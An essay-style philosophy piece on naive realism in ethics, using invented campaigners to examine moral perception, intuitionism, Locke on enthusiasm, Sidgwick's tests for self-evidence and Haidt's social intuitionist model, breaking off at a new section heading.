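# Naive realism in ethics: the belief that one has simply perceived the moral truth, and what goes wrong when people hold it

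## What it means to be a naive realist about ethics

Naive realism in ethics is the belief that one has perceived a moral truth directly, so that any informed and decent person who looked would see it too. For example, someone who believes this about the wrongness of eating meat thinks she saw that it is wrong, rather than reached a conclusion by steps that might have been mistaken. The term comes from the philosophy of perception by way of social psychology, and its moral sense is easiest to understand through the two older senses.

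In the philosophy of perception, naive realism is the view that the senses put us in direct contact with objects as they are. The tomato on the table is red and round, and a person who looks at it sees that redness and roundness. On an indirect realist account, the person perceives the tomato through a representation, and some of what the representation contains (the colour, on many accounts) depends as much on human eyes as on the tomato. Philosophers still defend refined versions of the direct view, and it describes fairly well how people treat what they see in everyday life. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) point out in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that even after learning the physics of colour, people go on treating the yellow of the kitchen wall as a property of the wall. Lee Ross, the Stanford psychologist who did most to bring the idea into his field, observed that people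 call their dog colour-blind but never say that the dog smells the world as it really is while they themselves are odour-blind (You Are Not So Smart, *Transcript* of a podcast interview).

### Ross and Ward's three tenets

In a 1996 chapter, Ross and his colleague Andrew Ward described the psychological sense of the term as three assumptions people make about their own view of events, policies and other people. People assume that they see things objectively, that other reasonable people with the same information will therefore agree with them, and that those who still disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

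The reasoning hangs together, which is part of why it is hard to shake. If my view is simply a reading of the facts, then the facts cannot explain why you read them differently, and the explanation has to be something about you. Gustav Ichheiser had described the move in 1949: people put disagreement down to "some basic intellectual and moral defect" in those who disagree. (Karl Popper attacked a close relative, the doctrine that truth once put before us is always recognisable, under the name of manifest truth.)

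Naive realists usually start with the kindest explanation for a disagreement, that perhaps the other person has seen different facts. If so, they assume, "the sharing or pooling of information should lead us to reach agreement" (Ross and Ward, quoted in *Naiver Realism*, Gehlbach, Fletcher and Robinson, 2023). Ross spent about forty years on dialogue between groups in conflict, including in Northern Ireland and the Middle East. He told his interviewer that plenty of people wanted to meet the other side to explain how things really are, but he had never met anyone who came because they thought they had things wrong and wanted the other side to correct them.

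People also seem to assume that they have seen enough of the facts to judge. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people in the United States an article about a school whose water supply was drying up, and asked whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read one side's three arguments and the neutral point. The people who read only one side rated their information just as adequate as the control group did, thought themselves just as competent to decide, and were somewhat more confident (71 against 65 on a scale of 100). Which side they had read shifted their recommendations by more than thirty percentage points, yet both one-sided groups expected about two-thirds of other people to agree with them. Some of them then read the missing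 arguments, and about two in three of these kept their first recommendation, with slightly less confidence. So sharing all the facts did not make everyone agree, even about a fictional school in which nobody had a stake.

### From oak trees to wrongs

Naive realism is usually harmless. Two people who look at an oak tree agree that it is an oak, and social life depends on such agreement. But Ross worried about words like "bigot". He said that calling someone a bigot feels just like calling an oak an oak, although what a speaker counts as a bigot depends far more on the speaker's own experience. Many moral words work this way. "Cruel", "exploitation" and "murder" feel like descriptions but also express a verdict, and fluent speakers apply them without noticing that they are judging. *Naïve Realism and Affirmative Action* (Sherman, Nelson and Ross, 2003) accordingly extends naive realism to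 objects of both "perception and evaluation".

In ethics, unlike elsewhere, the belief also makes an error seem like a character flaw. Someone who looks at cruelty and fails to see it seems to have something wrong with him as a person, whereas misjudging a thermostat is just a mistake. The definition therefore has to include decency as well as information.

Judith and Owen are two invented campaigners. Judith works to end animal farming. At nineteen she had a summer job on a pig farm, where she watched a man kill the runts of a litter against a concrete floor, and she has seen every farm that way since. Owen works to end abortion. He saw his daughter moving on an ultrasound screen at twelve weeks, and from then on he knew what an abortion was. Neither would admit to having adopted a theory. Judith would say she saw what people do to pigs, and Owen would say he saw a child.

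Either belief could be true, or both, or neither, and how Judith and Owen came to their beliefs doesn't settle it. Neither is at fault for thinking their own view is correct, because believing something means taking it to be true. Ross used to tell students that he could guess their politics: they were exactly as liberal as they thought it reasonable to be, with naive people to their left and callous people to their right. His guess was always right, because anyone who thought it more reasonable to be further left would already be there.

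If Judith makes an error, it is in moving from "It strikes me as plain that this is wrong" to "I have perceived that it is wrong and cannot be mistaken." The first is an accurate report of her state of mind. In the second, she assumes that her belief is true by using the word "perceived", since nobody can perceive what isn't there. She also rules out error, with no evidence beyond how plain the wrongness seems to her. Owen has the same kind of evidence for his belief about abortion. So does the doctor at the clinic where he pickets, who finds it just as plain that abortion is permissible, and at least one of them is wrong. Plainness therefore cannot guarantee truth, a point John Locke pressed against religious enthusiasts. It is harder to say whether plainness is some evidence of truth.

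Ross noted that people like Judith know experience, education and culture have shaped their views, but they count those influences as enlightenment in their own case and as bias in other people's. He and his interviewer discussed Dick Cheney, the American vice-president, whose views on gay rights some observers attributed to his having a gay daughter. Whether observers thought she had enlightened or biased him depended on what they already thought about gay rights. Similarly, Judith thinks her summer on the farm helped her see the moral truth, while the farmer thinks it clouded her judgment.

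Real partisans behave much like the invented ones. In 1989, Robinson, Keltner and colleagues questioned 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students from campus groups for *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (1995). They asked the students how far particular cases, practical consequences, moral considerations and political orientation had shaped their own views and those of the typical partisan on each side. The students thought political ideology had influenced them less than it had influenced either their opponents or their allies. Both sides also overestimated how far apart they were. On the researchers' scale of sympathy for women who chose abortion, the groups differed by about two points, but the pro-choice students guessed 3.3 and the pro-life students 3.7.

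None of this requires Judith to give up her view, or even to hold it weakly. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, grants that we would have different moral beliefs if we had been brought up differently, but denies that this is a special reason to distrust them. He says we should "apply normal standards for knowing, not specially raised standards". That seems right, but by normal standards, people who know things can still get things wrong, and they check for mistakes.

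### Moral realism, conviction and absolutism

Naive realism in ethics is easy to confuse with three other things, and critics of zealots often do so. The easiest to confuse it with is moral realism, partly because of the name. Moral realism is a thesis about moral claims. *Moral Realism* (2014) gives it two parts: people who judge that cruelty is wrong purport to report a fact, and some such reports are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* classifies opposing views by the same two points. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims purport to report facts, while error theorists accept that they do but think none of them is true.

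Realists usually add that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them. David Enoch illustrates this in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)* with the examples of fashion and smoking. Top hats would be in fashion if we all wore them and thought them smart, but smoking would still cause cancer even if we all thought it harmless. Enoch argues that sex discrimination is like smoking in this respect, and would be just as wrong if everyone in a society approved of it.

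A person can accept all of that without claiming unerring access to the facts. If anything, realism is a reason to doubt that one has such access. Rydenfelt (2023), in *Controversial views and moral realism*, takes up an idea from Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism: if truth is independent of everyone's opinion, then any opinion may be mistaken, even the best justified. Rydenfelt treats this view, called fallibilism, as a sign that people in a debate have assumed realism. Enoch, a firm realist, compares moral inquiry to a scientist's attempt to discover the laws of nature and warns that argument may force us to revise even our most deeply held beliefs. He also concedes that his tests show only what people aspire to when they talk about morality. Devout people, he notes, also talk about their doctrines as objective truths, which does not make the doctrines true.

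Someone can also be a naive realist without being a moral realist, though this is rarer. A man might think that right and wrong are only the customs of his people. He is not a moral realist, since on his view the moral truth would change if the customs did. But he may still be sure that he reads those customs without error, and that any decent neighbour reads them as he does. The terminology adds to the confusion, because *Naive Moral Fictionalism*, for one, uses "naïve moral realism" to mean the ordinary belief that moral values have an objective status, which is a much weaker belief than Judith's.

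Critics worry that objectivity in ethics encourages intolerance and dogmatism, and Enoch responds to them. The worry has some basis. Someone who regards moral claims as expressions of taste has little reason to accuse others of failing to see the moral truth, whereas a realist thinks there is a truth to see. But the realist must also believe that his own moral perception is reliable before he can be sure that the other person is the one who is mistaken.

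Strong moral conviction is also different from naive realism. Psychologists define moral conviction as the degree to which a person experiences an attitude as resting on fundamental right and wrong, and they measure it by asking people. A person can have strong conviction without naive realism. A doctor may oppose assisted dying on deeply held moral grounds, and resign a post over it, while believing that thoughtful colleagues weigh the same facts differently and might be right. A person can also be a naive realist about something they hardly care about, such as whether one ought to return a shopping trolley, if they find the answer obvious and think anyone who disputes it is obtuse.

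Absolutism, in the ordinary philosophical sense, is the view that some moral rule has no exceptions. *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver* uses the word more broadly, for the view that the answers to moral problems are fixed in advance, and contrasts it with a pragmatism that works them out in practice. A person can be an absolutist in the ordinary sense without being a naive realist, or the reverse. A philosopher may conclude after years of argument that lying is always wrong, and still remember that long arguments often contain mistakes. A nurse with no rules at all may be certain that this lie to this patient was right, and that anyone who had been in the room would have seen it.

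Judith could give up naive realism and still think that there is a fact about whether farming animals is wrong, that the question matters more than almost anything, and that an appetite for bacon never justifies farming them. She would only have to accept that she might be mistaken, and that a farmer who has thought about it and disagrees need not be ignorant or wicked.

### Why reformers are exposed

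Most people are probably naive realists about some moral question. Those whose views match their neighbours' seldom find out that they are, because they don't meet the disagreement that a reformer meets every day.

A moral reformer disagrees with received opinion, so she cannot appeal to it, and she is right not to defer to it. In Enoch's example, the society that approves of sex discrimination is the one that needs reforming. Rydenfelt makes much the same point about controversial proposals in medical ethics, which majority agreement does not settle, even when the majority includes many experts. But the reformer then needs another answer when people ask why they should believe her. She can argue, but that is slow, and her opponents have arguments too. She can point to scripture or to consequences, if her audience accepts the scripture or cares about the consequences. Saying that she has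 seen the wrong for herself is much quicker. It requires no credentials, and it explains how she could be right when nearly everyone else is wrong, since she would have seen something they had not.

Judith loses a check on her views that other people have without noticing it. Disagreement is ordinarily a reason, if sometimes a weak one, to look again. Once she has decided, perhaps correctly, that the majority's opinion about pigs is worthless, she can easily discount its opinion about whether her tactics work, or whether a particular farmer is lying. Sherman and colleagues note that in a heated debate people are reluctant to reveal doubts, which can look like weakness, so they appear more confident than they are, to their own side as well as to the other. Judith's fellow campaigners may be less sure than they sound, and none of them can easily tell how sure the others are.

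If Judith believes she cannot be mistaken, she has to decide whether the farmer disagrees because he doesn't know, doesn't want to know or doesn't care. Her answer affects how she thinks she may treat him, since she may try to inform him if she thinks he is ignorant but refuse to negotiate if she thinks he is wicked. *Objectivity Illusion and Polarization* offers some evidence for these early steps from certainty to hostility. In research on the 2016 American presidential election, it found that the more partisans credited their own side with objectivity and the other with bias, the more closed-minded and hostile to their opponents they later were, even after allowing for how partisan they had been at the start. This is a correlation, and something else about such people may explain both. Judith also seldom reaches her conclusions alone. Her colleagues see the matter as she does, and their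 agreement feels to her like independent confirmation, but any who begin to see it differently may keep quiet or leave.

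## Whether moral truth can be perceived, and whether feeling sure shows it

Judith says that she saw the wrongness of farming on the day she watched a man kill the runts of a litter. Ethical intuitionists hold that people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Over roughly the past twenty years, other philosophers have defended the more literal claim that we perceive right and wrong through our senses. Werner (2019) writes that moral perception "has made something of a comeback". If either group is right, Judith could have seen the wrongness, as she says. But she may still be unable to tell that she did from how plain the wrong seemed.

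### The burning cat

Much of the debate goes back to an example in Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977). Someone rounds a corner and finds a group of young hoodlums pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight. Harman says she doesn't have to work anything out: "you can see that it is wrong".

Harman accepts that a moral opinion can be an observation in one good sense, because it can result directly from perceiving something, as any other opinion can. The observer's prior beliefs don't change this. She must already know something about children, cats and fire to see children burning a cat at all. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "There goes a proton" also relies on a good deal of theory.

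Harman argues that the two observations differ in what we must assume to explain them. To explain why the physicist thought "proton", we can reasonably suppose that a proton caused the trail he saw. If his training alone could explain the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. To explain why the woman at the corner thought "wrong", we need the cat, the fire and her moral sensibility, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really was wrong. Harman considers one possible exception, in which the children burn the cat precisely because it is wrong. He answers that their belief that it was wrong would explain what they did, whether or not the belief was true. On his view, then, Judith's reaction is good evidence about Judith and about what the man did to the piglets, but not about whether he did wrong.

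The best-known reply comes from Robert Audi of the University of Notre Dame, in *Moral Perception Defended* (2015). Audi agrees that we don't see wrongness the way we see colour. A dog can see a deed that is wrong, but seeing its wrongness takes more. Acts are wrong because of their other features, such as being a lie or a stabbing. Audi argues that we see the wrongness by seeing those features and responding to them, much as we see that a cliff is dangerous by seeing that it is steep and slippery. The response is partly a feeling, perhaps revulsion or just a sense that the deed doesn't fit the situation. It is part of the experience of seeing the deed, and the observer doesn't infer it from any premise. Audi thinks the features that make an act wrong cause the perception, so the wrongness doesn't have to act on our eyes separately.

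That answers the charge that moral perception is impossible, but it does less to show whose moral perception is accurate. Two people may see the same features and respond differently, and the same causal explanation applies to both. To say which person has responded to a real wrong, Audi needs a connection between the features and wrongness. He assumes that we can know some such connections independently of experience. So even on his account, what people see gets some of its moral authority from principles they did not learn from experience.

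Pekka Väyrynen, a philosopher at Leeds, doubts that any of this is perception. Väyrynen (2017), in *Doubts about Moral Perception*, compares two people who watch the cat burn. Norma reacts as most people would, with horror, and the act strikes her at once as bad. Alex cannot feel empathy. He recognises from the cat's cries that it is in distress, applies the moral rules he has learned, and concludes that the act is bad. Defenders of moral perception explain the difference by saying that badness enters into what Norma perceives and not into what Alex perceives. Väyrynen thinks that both of them move in thought from what they see, with the help of what they already believe about cruelty, to a moral verdict. Norma has had so much practice, and feels so strongly, that she doesn't notice the step. (Reiland similarly puts the contrast down to Norma's empathy.)

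Väyrynen gives two further reasons. A photograph or description of a cruel act can prompt the same reaction as the act itself, which suggests that the reaction comes from a general ability that doesn't depend on the senses. People also check moral impressions differently from visual ones. Someone who suspects an optical illusion looks again or fetches a ruler, whereas someone who doubts her own moral reaction usually imagines the scene from another point of view or looks for a relevant fact she has missed.

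A simpler objection is that wrongness doesn't look like anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* credits this partly to Michael Huemer, who is an intuitionist, so one can believe in moral intuition without believing in moral perception. Justin McBrayer replies that danger has no single look either, yet we can see that a rattlesnake and a loaded gun are both dangerous.

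Which account is right may not matter much for Judith, because she could be wrong under any of them. If farming is permissible, she only seemed to see that it was wrong, and the experience may have felt just the same as really seeing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who watches a father hug his child and sees it as good, but knows that the father has a criminal record of incest. On one account, the hug still seems good to her, but she no longer has adequate reason to believe that it is.

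Judith's claim about what she saw also goes far beyond what was in front of her. She watched one man kill some piglets. On Audi's account, she might be able to perceive that he wronged them, but she has to generalise to conclude that all animal farming is wrong, including on farms she has never visited. Owen's claim goes beyond what he saw in a different way. He saw a moving fetus on the ultrasound screen, and the doctor at the clinic would see the same picture. A scan can't show whether the fetus is a child in the sense in which killing a child is murder.

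### What intuitionists mean by self-evident

Most intuitionists appeal to self-evidence rather than perception. They hold that a person who fully understands certain basic moral propositions can justifiably believe them without further argument. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for such propositions in *The Methods of Ethics*. He accepted, among others, the principle that each person's good matters as much as anyone else's. G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross (an Oxford philosopher, not the psychologist Lee Ross) defended their own versions of intuitionism early in the twentieth century, and Audi and Huemer do so today.

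Intuitionists are more careful than their reputation suggests. Moore (1903), in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, warns that a proposition's seeming true "can never be a valid argument that true it really is". He rejects the view that pleasure is the only good because its falsehood is evident to him. He thinks this is a sufficient reason to reject the view, but not what makes it false. He adds that if a claim's only support were "I cannot think otherwise", it wouldn't be self-evident, since it would rest on a fact about the person making it. Moore therefore distinguishes a reason for believing something from a guarantee that it is true, while a naive realist treats them as the same.

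In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross held that we have self-evident duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, but only other things being equal. When duties conflict, he thought, what we ought to do on balance is never self-evident, and we can only form an opinion that may be wrong. Reformers' demands nearly always rest on opinions of this kind. Judith may find it self-evident that an animal's suffering counts against causing it. But to conclude that farming should end, she has to weigh the suffering against people's livelihoods and diets, so by Ross's standards her conclusion is an opinion, even if it is a good one.

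### Locke on people who are "sure, because they are sure"

The classic attack on certainty of Judith's kind is John Locke's chapter "Of Enthusiasm", which he added to the fourth edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700. An "enthusiast" then meant someone who wrongly believed that God had inspired him directly, and critics applied the word above all to the Quakers, who spoke of an inner light. Locke accepted that God could enlighten people, but he asked how they could tell that God had done so.

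Enthusiasts said that they saw the light as plainly as the sun at noon, and that asking them to prove it would be ridiculous. Locke first removes the metaphor of seeing and feeling, and says that all that remains is that "they are sure, because they are sure".

He then asks whether they perceive that the proposition is true or that God revealed it. A person can see that a theorem in Euclid is true without supposing that God told him so. If the enthusiast perceives that his proposition is true, because it is self-evident or because he has a proof, he knows it as anyone else might and doesn't need a revelation. If he doesn't, he is taking God's word for it, and he needs some reason to think that the word is God's. The only reason he can offer is the strength of the light, and the light turns out to be his own strong conviction. So he reasons in a circle, believing the proposition because God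 revealed it and thinking God revealed it because he believes it so firmly.

Locke also has an argument that doesn't depend on the circle. Zealots on opposite sides are equally sure of themselves, so if the strength of a conviction showed that it came from God, God would be contradicting himself. "Crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight", Locke writes. He points out that St Paul sincerely believed he was doing right when he persecuted the Christians. The prophets, by contrast, looked for confirmation. Gideon asked for a sign, and Moses, even after hearing a voice from a burning bush, did not go to Pharaoh until he had seen a second miracle.

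The Quakers had a better answer than Locke lets on, as Boespflug and Pasnau show in *Locke on Enthusiasm*. Robert Barclay, their leading theologian, wrote in 1678 that inward revelation is evident in itself and moves the mind to assent, just as the basic truths of logic do. On this view, a Quaker no more needs to prove a revelation than anyone needs to prove the principle of non-contradiction. Locke's answer is that a self-evident truth has to do more than compel belief. We must also be able to see how the ideas in it fit together, and we can't do that with doctrines like the resurrection, which he places beyond the reach of reason. But to explain why we should trust ourselves about how ideas fit together, Locke also appeals to compulsion, saying that such knowledge is irresistible, "like bright sunshine". Boespflug and Pasnau suspect that every theory of knowledge eventually runs into this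 problem.

Part of this doesn't apply to a reformer who doesn't mention God. Judith isn't taking anyone's word, so she has no divine speaker to identify. The claim that it is wrong to torment an animal for fun isn't beyond reason in the way that the resurrection is, and she can say that she perceives its truth directly, which Locke allows people to do. She also needn't argue from her own certainty. Someone who sees a cat doesn't infer that it is there from how clear the sight is. Likewise, if Judith watches the man kill the piglets and simply comes to believe that he is wronging them, she hasn't reasoned in a circle.

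Somebody may ask how she knows that she perceived this and didn't pick it up from her friends or from the shock. "I perceived it" is a claim about where her belief came from, as "God revealed it" was. If she replies that it could be this clear to her only if she had perceived it, she is arguing in a circle, because she uses the clarity to prove the perception and the perception to justify relying on the clarity. She could instead describe what the man did and explain what was wrong with it. That would be a good answer, and the farmer could examine it for himself, but her case would then rest on those reasons, and "I saw it" would add nothing to them.

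The example of the opposed zealots applies to ethics too, since Owen and the doctor at the clinic are equally sure. Still, Locke goes too far when he concludes that strength of conviction is "no evidence at all". Two honest witnesses can contradict each other about the colour of a car without making all testimony worthless. Suppose, to invent a figure, that people who feel sure of the answer to a yes-or-no moral question are right 80 per cent of the time. With nothing else to go on, the odds that one such person is right are four to one. If a second person, equally reliable and judging independently, is equally sure of the opposite, the odds fall to evens. So feeling sure might be some evidence until an equally good judge feels sure of the opposite. But nobody has a list of correct moral answers from which to work out the real percentage, so although Judith's certainty may be some evidence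 that she is right, she can't tell how much.

### Sidgwick's four tests

Like the enthusiasts, Sidgwick thought that some truths need no proof, but he agreed with Locke that people are easily fooled about which ones. He set out four conditions that an apparently self-evident proposition must meet before we can treat it as having the highest certainty attainable.

Its terms must be clear and precise. When Judith says "Farming animals is wrong," it's unclear whether she objects to mussel farms, or to keeping a few hens that die of old age. Owen's "Abortion kills a child" leaves open whether a day-old embryo is a child, and whether a doctor may end a pregnancy that would otherwise kill the woman. Both could make their claims more precise, but fewer people would then agree with them. Sidgwick examined the morality of common sense and found that people agree on its maxims only as long as the maxims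 stay vague. Nearly everyone, including the pig farmer, accepts that we shouldn't make animals suffer for no good reason. But the farmer rejects the more precise claim that no one may raise a pig for meat, however well it lives.

The proposition must also still seem self-evident after careful reflection. Sidgwick warns that any strong feeling "is apt to transform itself into the semblance of an intuition", and that an opinion can come to seem self-evident because we have heard it so often. Etiquette is his best example. People see what is polite as clearly as they see what is right, although custom is generally the final authority on politeness. Judith had a shock at nineteen and has spent the years since among people who share her conclusion. Owen was an expectant father when he saw the scan. These facts are a reason to test their beliefs where the feeling is weaker, though they aren't evidence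 against the beliefs. Judith could ask herself whether a painless death on a good farm still strikes her as plainly wrong. Owen could imagine a scan at six weeks, from a stranger's pregnancy. If neither judgment changes, both pass the test, although Sidgwick admits that reflection doesn't fully protect against error.

The next test is consistency. Judith may think that a grain farmer is entitled to poison rats, and Owen may never have objected to fertility clinics that discard embryos. Sidgwick criticizes moralists who put such conflicts aside for later. If two principles conflict, at least one of them needs qualifying, and the qualified version may no longer seem self-evident. But people can become consistent without becoming right. Peter Singer argues that anyone who would save a child drowning nearby should also help a starving child far away. In *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*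 (2017), the philosopher Nicholas Smyth points out that a xenophobe can remove the inconsistency by deciding that distance matters morally.

Sidgwick's last condition is that competent judges don't disagree. Truth is the same for everyone, so if my judgment conflicts with yours, one of us has made a mistake. If I have no more reason to suspect your mind than my own, comparing the two judgments "necessarily reduces me temporarily to a state of neutrality". Judith and Owen both fail this condition if each has at least one opponent who is as well informed and thoughtful as they are and has no more at stake, which is very likely. They don't have to give up their beliefs. Sidgwick describes a mind that alternates between affirming the proposition and being neutral about it, which is far less than certainty but isn't disbelief.

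This last condition leaves room for reformers, even though the first person to notice a wrong won't find much agreement. Sidgwick requires neutrality only when I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself. An early opponent of slavery could point out that slaveholders made money from it. She needed some independent account like this of how the slaveholder had gone wrong, because anyone could dismiss any opponent by treating the disagreement itself as proof of faulty judgment.

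### Why so many people missed it

Smyth thinks that everyone who claims moral knowledge owes such an account, which he calls a theory of error. Suppose that Suzy looks into an aquarium and believes that a stick in it is bent. She can defend her belief by saying that human eyesight is reliable. If a thousand people with normal sight agree with her and one doesn't, she needn't worry. But if ten thousand people with normal sight say that the stick is straight, she can no longer appeal to eyesight, because theirs is as good as hers. She can't just repeat that they are mistaken, and has to find something that went wrong in their case but not in hers.

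The moral case is like the one with ten thousand dissenters, since most societies in history accepted slavery and denied that men and women are equals. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, uses this to improve on an argument J. L. Mackie made in 1977. Mackie thought it more plausible that moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life than that most societies have had a badly distorted perception of objective values. This is a weak argument against the existence of moral truths, because people disagree about many things that have true answers. Smyth instead uses the disagreement to question how reliably we discover moral truths. Moral realists usually think that sincere and unbiased people, in reasonable conditions, are likely to discover them. Every society has had sincere people who thought about morality, yet whole societies have rejected what a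 modern egalitarian regards as most certain. If she can't say what went wrong with them and not with her, it begins to look as if she is right only by luck.

Realists usually have an explanation for moral disagreement. Enoch mentions self-interest, manipulation by others and the ordinary limits of human thinking. Smyth replies that these would be enough if we were explaining a disagreement between two other groups, but since we are one of the parties, we have to show that the same influences haven't distorted our own beliefs. Class interest helped keep medieval elites attached to the divine right of kings, but according to one history of liberalism, the lower and middle classes also had an interest in the egalitarian ideas they adopted, because they feared the terror of authoritarian rulers. Judith can likewise point to the farmer's income, but her job with the campaign gives her an interest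 too.

A more popular explanation is that people in the past had their facts wrong. Ralph Wedgwood says this about Aristotle, who defended some forms of slavery. Aristotle believed that non-Greeks were so inferior in intelligence that slavery was good for them. If that belief was the source of his error, he may have shared our basic moral principles and needed only better information. Smyth has two objections to explanations of this kind. One is that the supposed facts are often themselves moral judgments. Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot, wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could really be human. His ground was that Jews denied the Son of God, which was true. He wasn't mistaken about anatomy, and he can hardly have thought that Jews lacked reason, since he was addressing arguments to them. We reject the moral conclusion he drew from their denial.

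The other objection is that people often find the facts after they have reached the verdict. Someone who says we should exterminate cockroaches because they spread disease would probably still want to exterminate them if he learned that they don't, because they disgust him. The death penalty may be similar. Smyth asks readers whether they would change sides if they learned that their opponents were right about deterrence, and he bets that most wouldn't. He also calculates roughly that if gut feeling explains 75 per cent of moral beliefs, it explains both parties' beliefs in 56 per cent of disagreements (0.75 × 0.75), while factual beliefs explain both in only 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.25). He grants that better information could sometimes settle the remaining 38 per cent. But the 75 per cent is an assumption, and the multiplication treats the two people's beliefs as unrelated, so the figures illustrate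 his view without supporting it.

Smyth's question about deterrence is worth asking any campaigner. Judith would presumably give up her cause if she learned that pigs feel nothing. But the farmer already agrees that pigs feel pain, and Owen and the doctor could agree on every detail of how a fetus develops. Agreeing on the facts would probably not end either dispute.

Smyth thinks that intuitionists have particular trouble explaining why people in the past were wrong about morality. They can't say that those people reasoned badly or lacked evidence, since a self-evident truth requires neither reasoning nor evidence. The only explanation left seems to be that people didn't understand it, but it is hard to believe that whole civilisations couldn't understand the statement that one person's welfare matters as much as another's. Ross said that earlier generations lacked the necessary maturity.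 Unless "maturity" means something more than agreeing with us, he is only repeating that they were wrong. Naive realists are prone to the same mistake. John Smith, a seventeenth-century divine whom Locke counted among the enthusiasts, wrote that the truth shines on good men like the noonday sun and that only people who had defiled their souls with vice could question it, but his only evidence of their vice seems to have been that they questioned it.

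Smyth's demand may be too strong if it means that nobody can have moral knowledge without a satisfactory theory of error. A slave in 1800 surely knew that slavery was wrong, even though he had an interest in thinking so, just as his owner had an interest in denying it, and may have had no theory that would satisfy a philosopher. Smyth acknowledges that some philosophers reject the principle behind the demand and hold that strong direct evidence can justify a belief even when equally reliable people disagree. He also suspects that realists can meet the challenge, though not with their current theories. I think he establishes the more modest point that "they couldn't see it" doesn't explain anything until someone says why they couldn't.

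### The intuitionists' reply

Intuitionists reply to all this by first pointing out how little they claim. James Pryor holds that ordinary perceptual experience justifies us in believing what we seem to see, without support from other beliefs, until we have a reason not to. Huemer says the same about intellectual impressions, including moral ones: if something seems true to you, that gives you some reason to believe it, as long as you have no grounds for doubt. Audi likewise insists that a belief can rest on no other belief and still give way to contrary evidence. Zealots who disagree are therefore not a problem for this view, which holds that each began with some justification and now has a reason for doubt.

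They add that self-evident doesn't mean obvious. Sidgwick, in *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879), explains that a principle may be knowable without reference to any other, even if a particular person needs some reasoning to connect it with what he already accepts. So a principle may be self-evident even though millions of people have denied it, because they may never have given it the right kind of attention. Smyth fairly objects that egalitarians don't spend much time pondering the case for inequality either. But this part of the reply is a bigger problem for naive realism than for intuitionism. If an informed and decent person can consider a self-evident truth and fail to see it, Judith can't infer from the farmer's failure that he is ignorant or wicked.

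Their last point is the strongest. All inquiry must start from something that seems true. We can't show that memory is reliable without relying on memory. Even Locke ended with a light that he couldn't resist. Anyone who dismisses moral intuitions because nothing further supports them should also dismiss perception and logic, to be consistent. Harman's and Smyth's arguments, too, depend on premises that strike their readers as plausible.

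That is a good answer to someone who says that intuitions count for nothing, but we have many more ways of detecting errors in eyesight than in moral intuition. Someone who misjudges the depth of a river finds out on stepping in, whereas a society can be wrong about slavery for a thousand years without the people who are wrong meeting any correction as quick or as clear. Because such corrections are rarer in ethics, people have more need there of the slower checks that Sidgwick described.

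Judith may therefore have perceived a real wrong at nineteen, and she is entitled to start from what she saw. But she can't tell from its clarity whether she perceived a wrong or only seemed to, because a mistaken impression might have been just as clear. Paul's supposed duty to persecute the Christians was that clear to him. To find out, she would have to say what made the killing wrong, and then check whether her answer holds for very different farms.

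## How moral beliefs come to feel like facts and stop being checked

As Judith remembers it, she looked and knew that killing the piglets was wrong, without having to work it out. Psychologists can't say whether she was right, but they can partly explain why a moral judgment would feel like seeing. They have also studied whether people who hold a belief in this way still notice when they might be mistaken, though those results are less settled.

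### Judging first and finding reasons afterwards

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) begins with a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, travelling together in France. One night they decide to have sex because they think it would be interesting and fun. She is on the pill, and he uses a condom as well. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it as a secret that makes them feel closer. Haidt then asks whether it was OK for them to have sex.

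Most people immediately say no, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember that the pair used contraception. They say the pair will get hurt, although nobody in the story does. Many end up saying something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt and his colleagues called this state moral dumbfounding.

Haidt took it as a clue to how moral judgment works in general. He defines a moral intuition as a verdict that appears suddenly in consciousness, along with a feeling of liking or disliking, without the person being aware of any steps that led to it. Reasoning is slower, and at least some of its steps are conscious. In his social intuitionist model, intuition usually produces the verdict and reasoning comes later, when someone asks for a justification. The person then argues like a lawyer defending a client. The model is "social" because the reasons we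 give can set off new intuitions in other people, and because a friend's disapproval can change our view without any argument. People sometimes reason their way to a new verdict on their own, or reach one by imagining themselves in someone else's place, but Haidt thinks this is uncommon.

If he is right, it's easy to understand why Judith talks about seeing. When she looks at a tomato, she is aware of the tomato and not of the processing in her eyes and brain. A moral verdict that arrives in the same way, complete and with no sign of how it was formed, would naturally seem like something she saw. She wouldn't notice what her upbringing or her friends had contributed to it, so she would have no reason to suspect their influence. Later she would collect arguments against farming and think they were what had convinced her. Haidt calls this mistake the wag-the-dog illusion (the judgment is the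 dog and the reasoning is its tail), and he suggests that it may be one of the mechanisms behind naive realism.

People can be wrong about why they acted as they did. In an experiment that Haidt describes, Nisbett and Schachter gave people electric shocks, and gave some of them a dummy pill said to cause palpitations and a fluttering stomach. Those who took the pill put up with four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. But only a quarter of them said this had occurred to them. The others made up explanations, and one thought he might have got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

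Much of Haidt's evidence has nothing to do with morality, and he offers the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The model also doesn't imply that intuitions are wrong. Haidt thinks quick mental operations are generally quite accurate.

### Did anyone believe the story?

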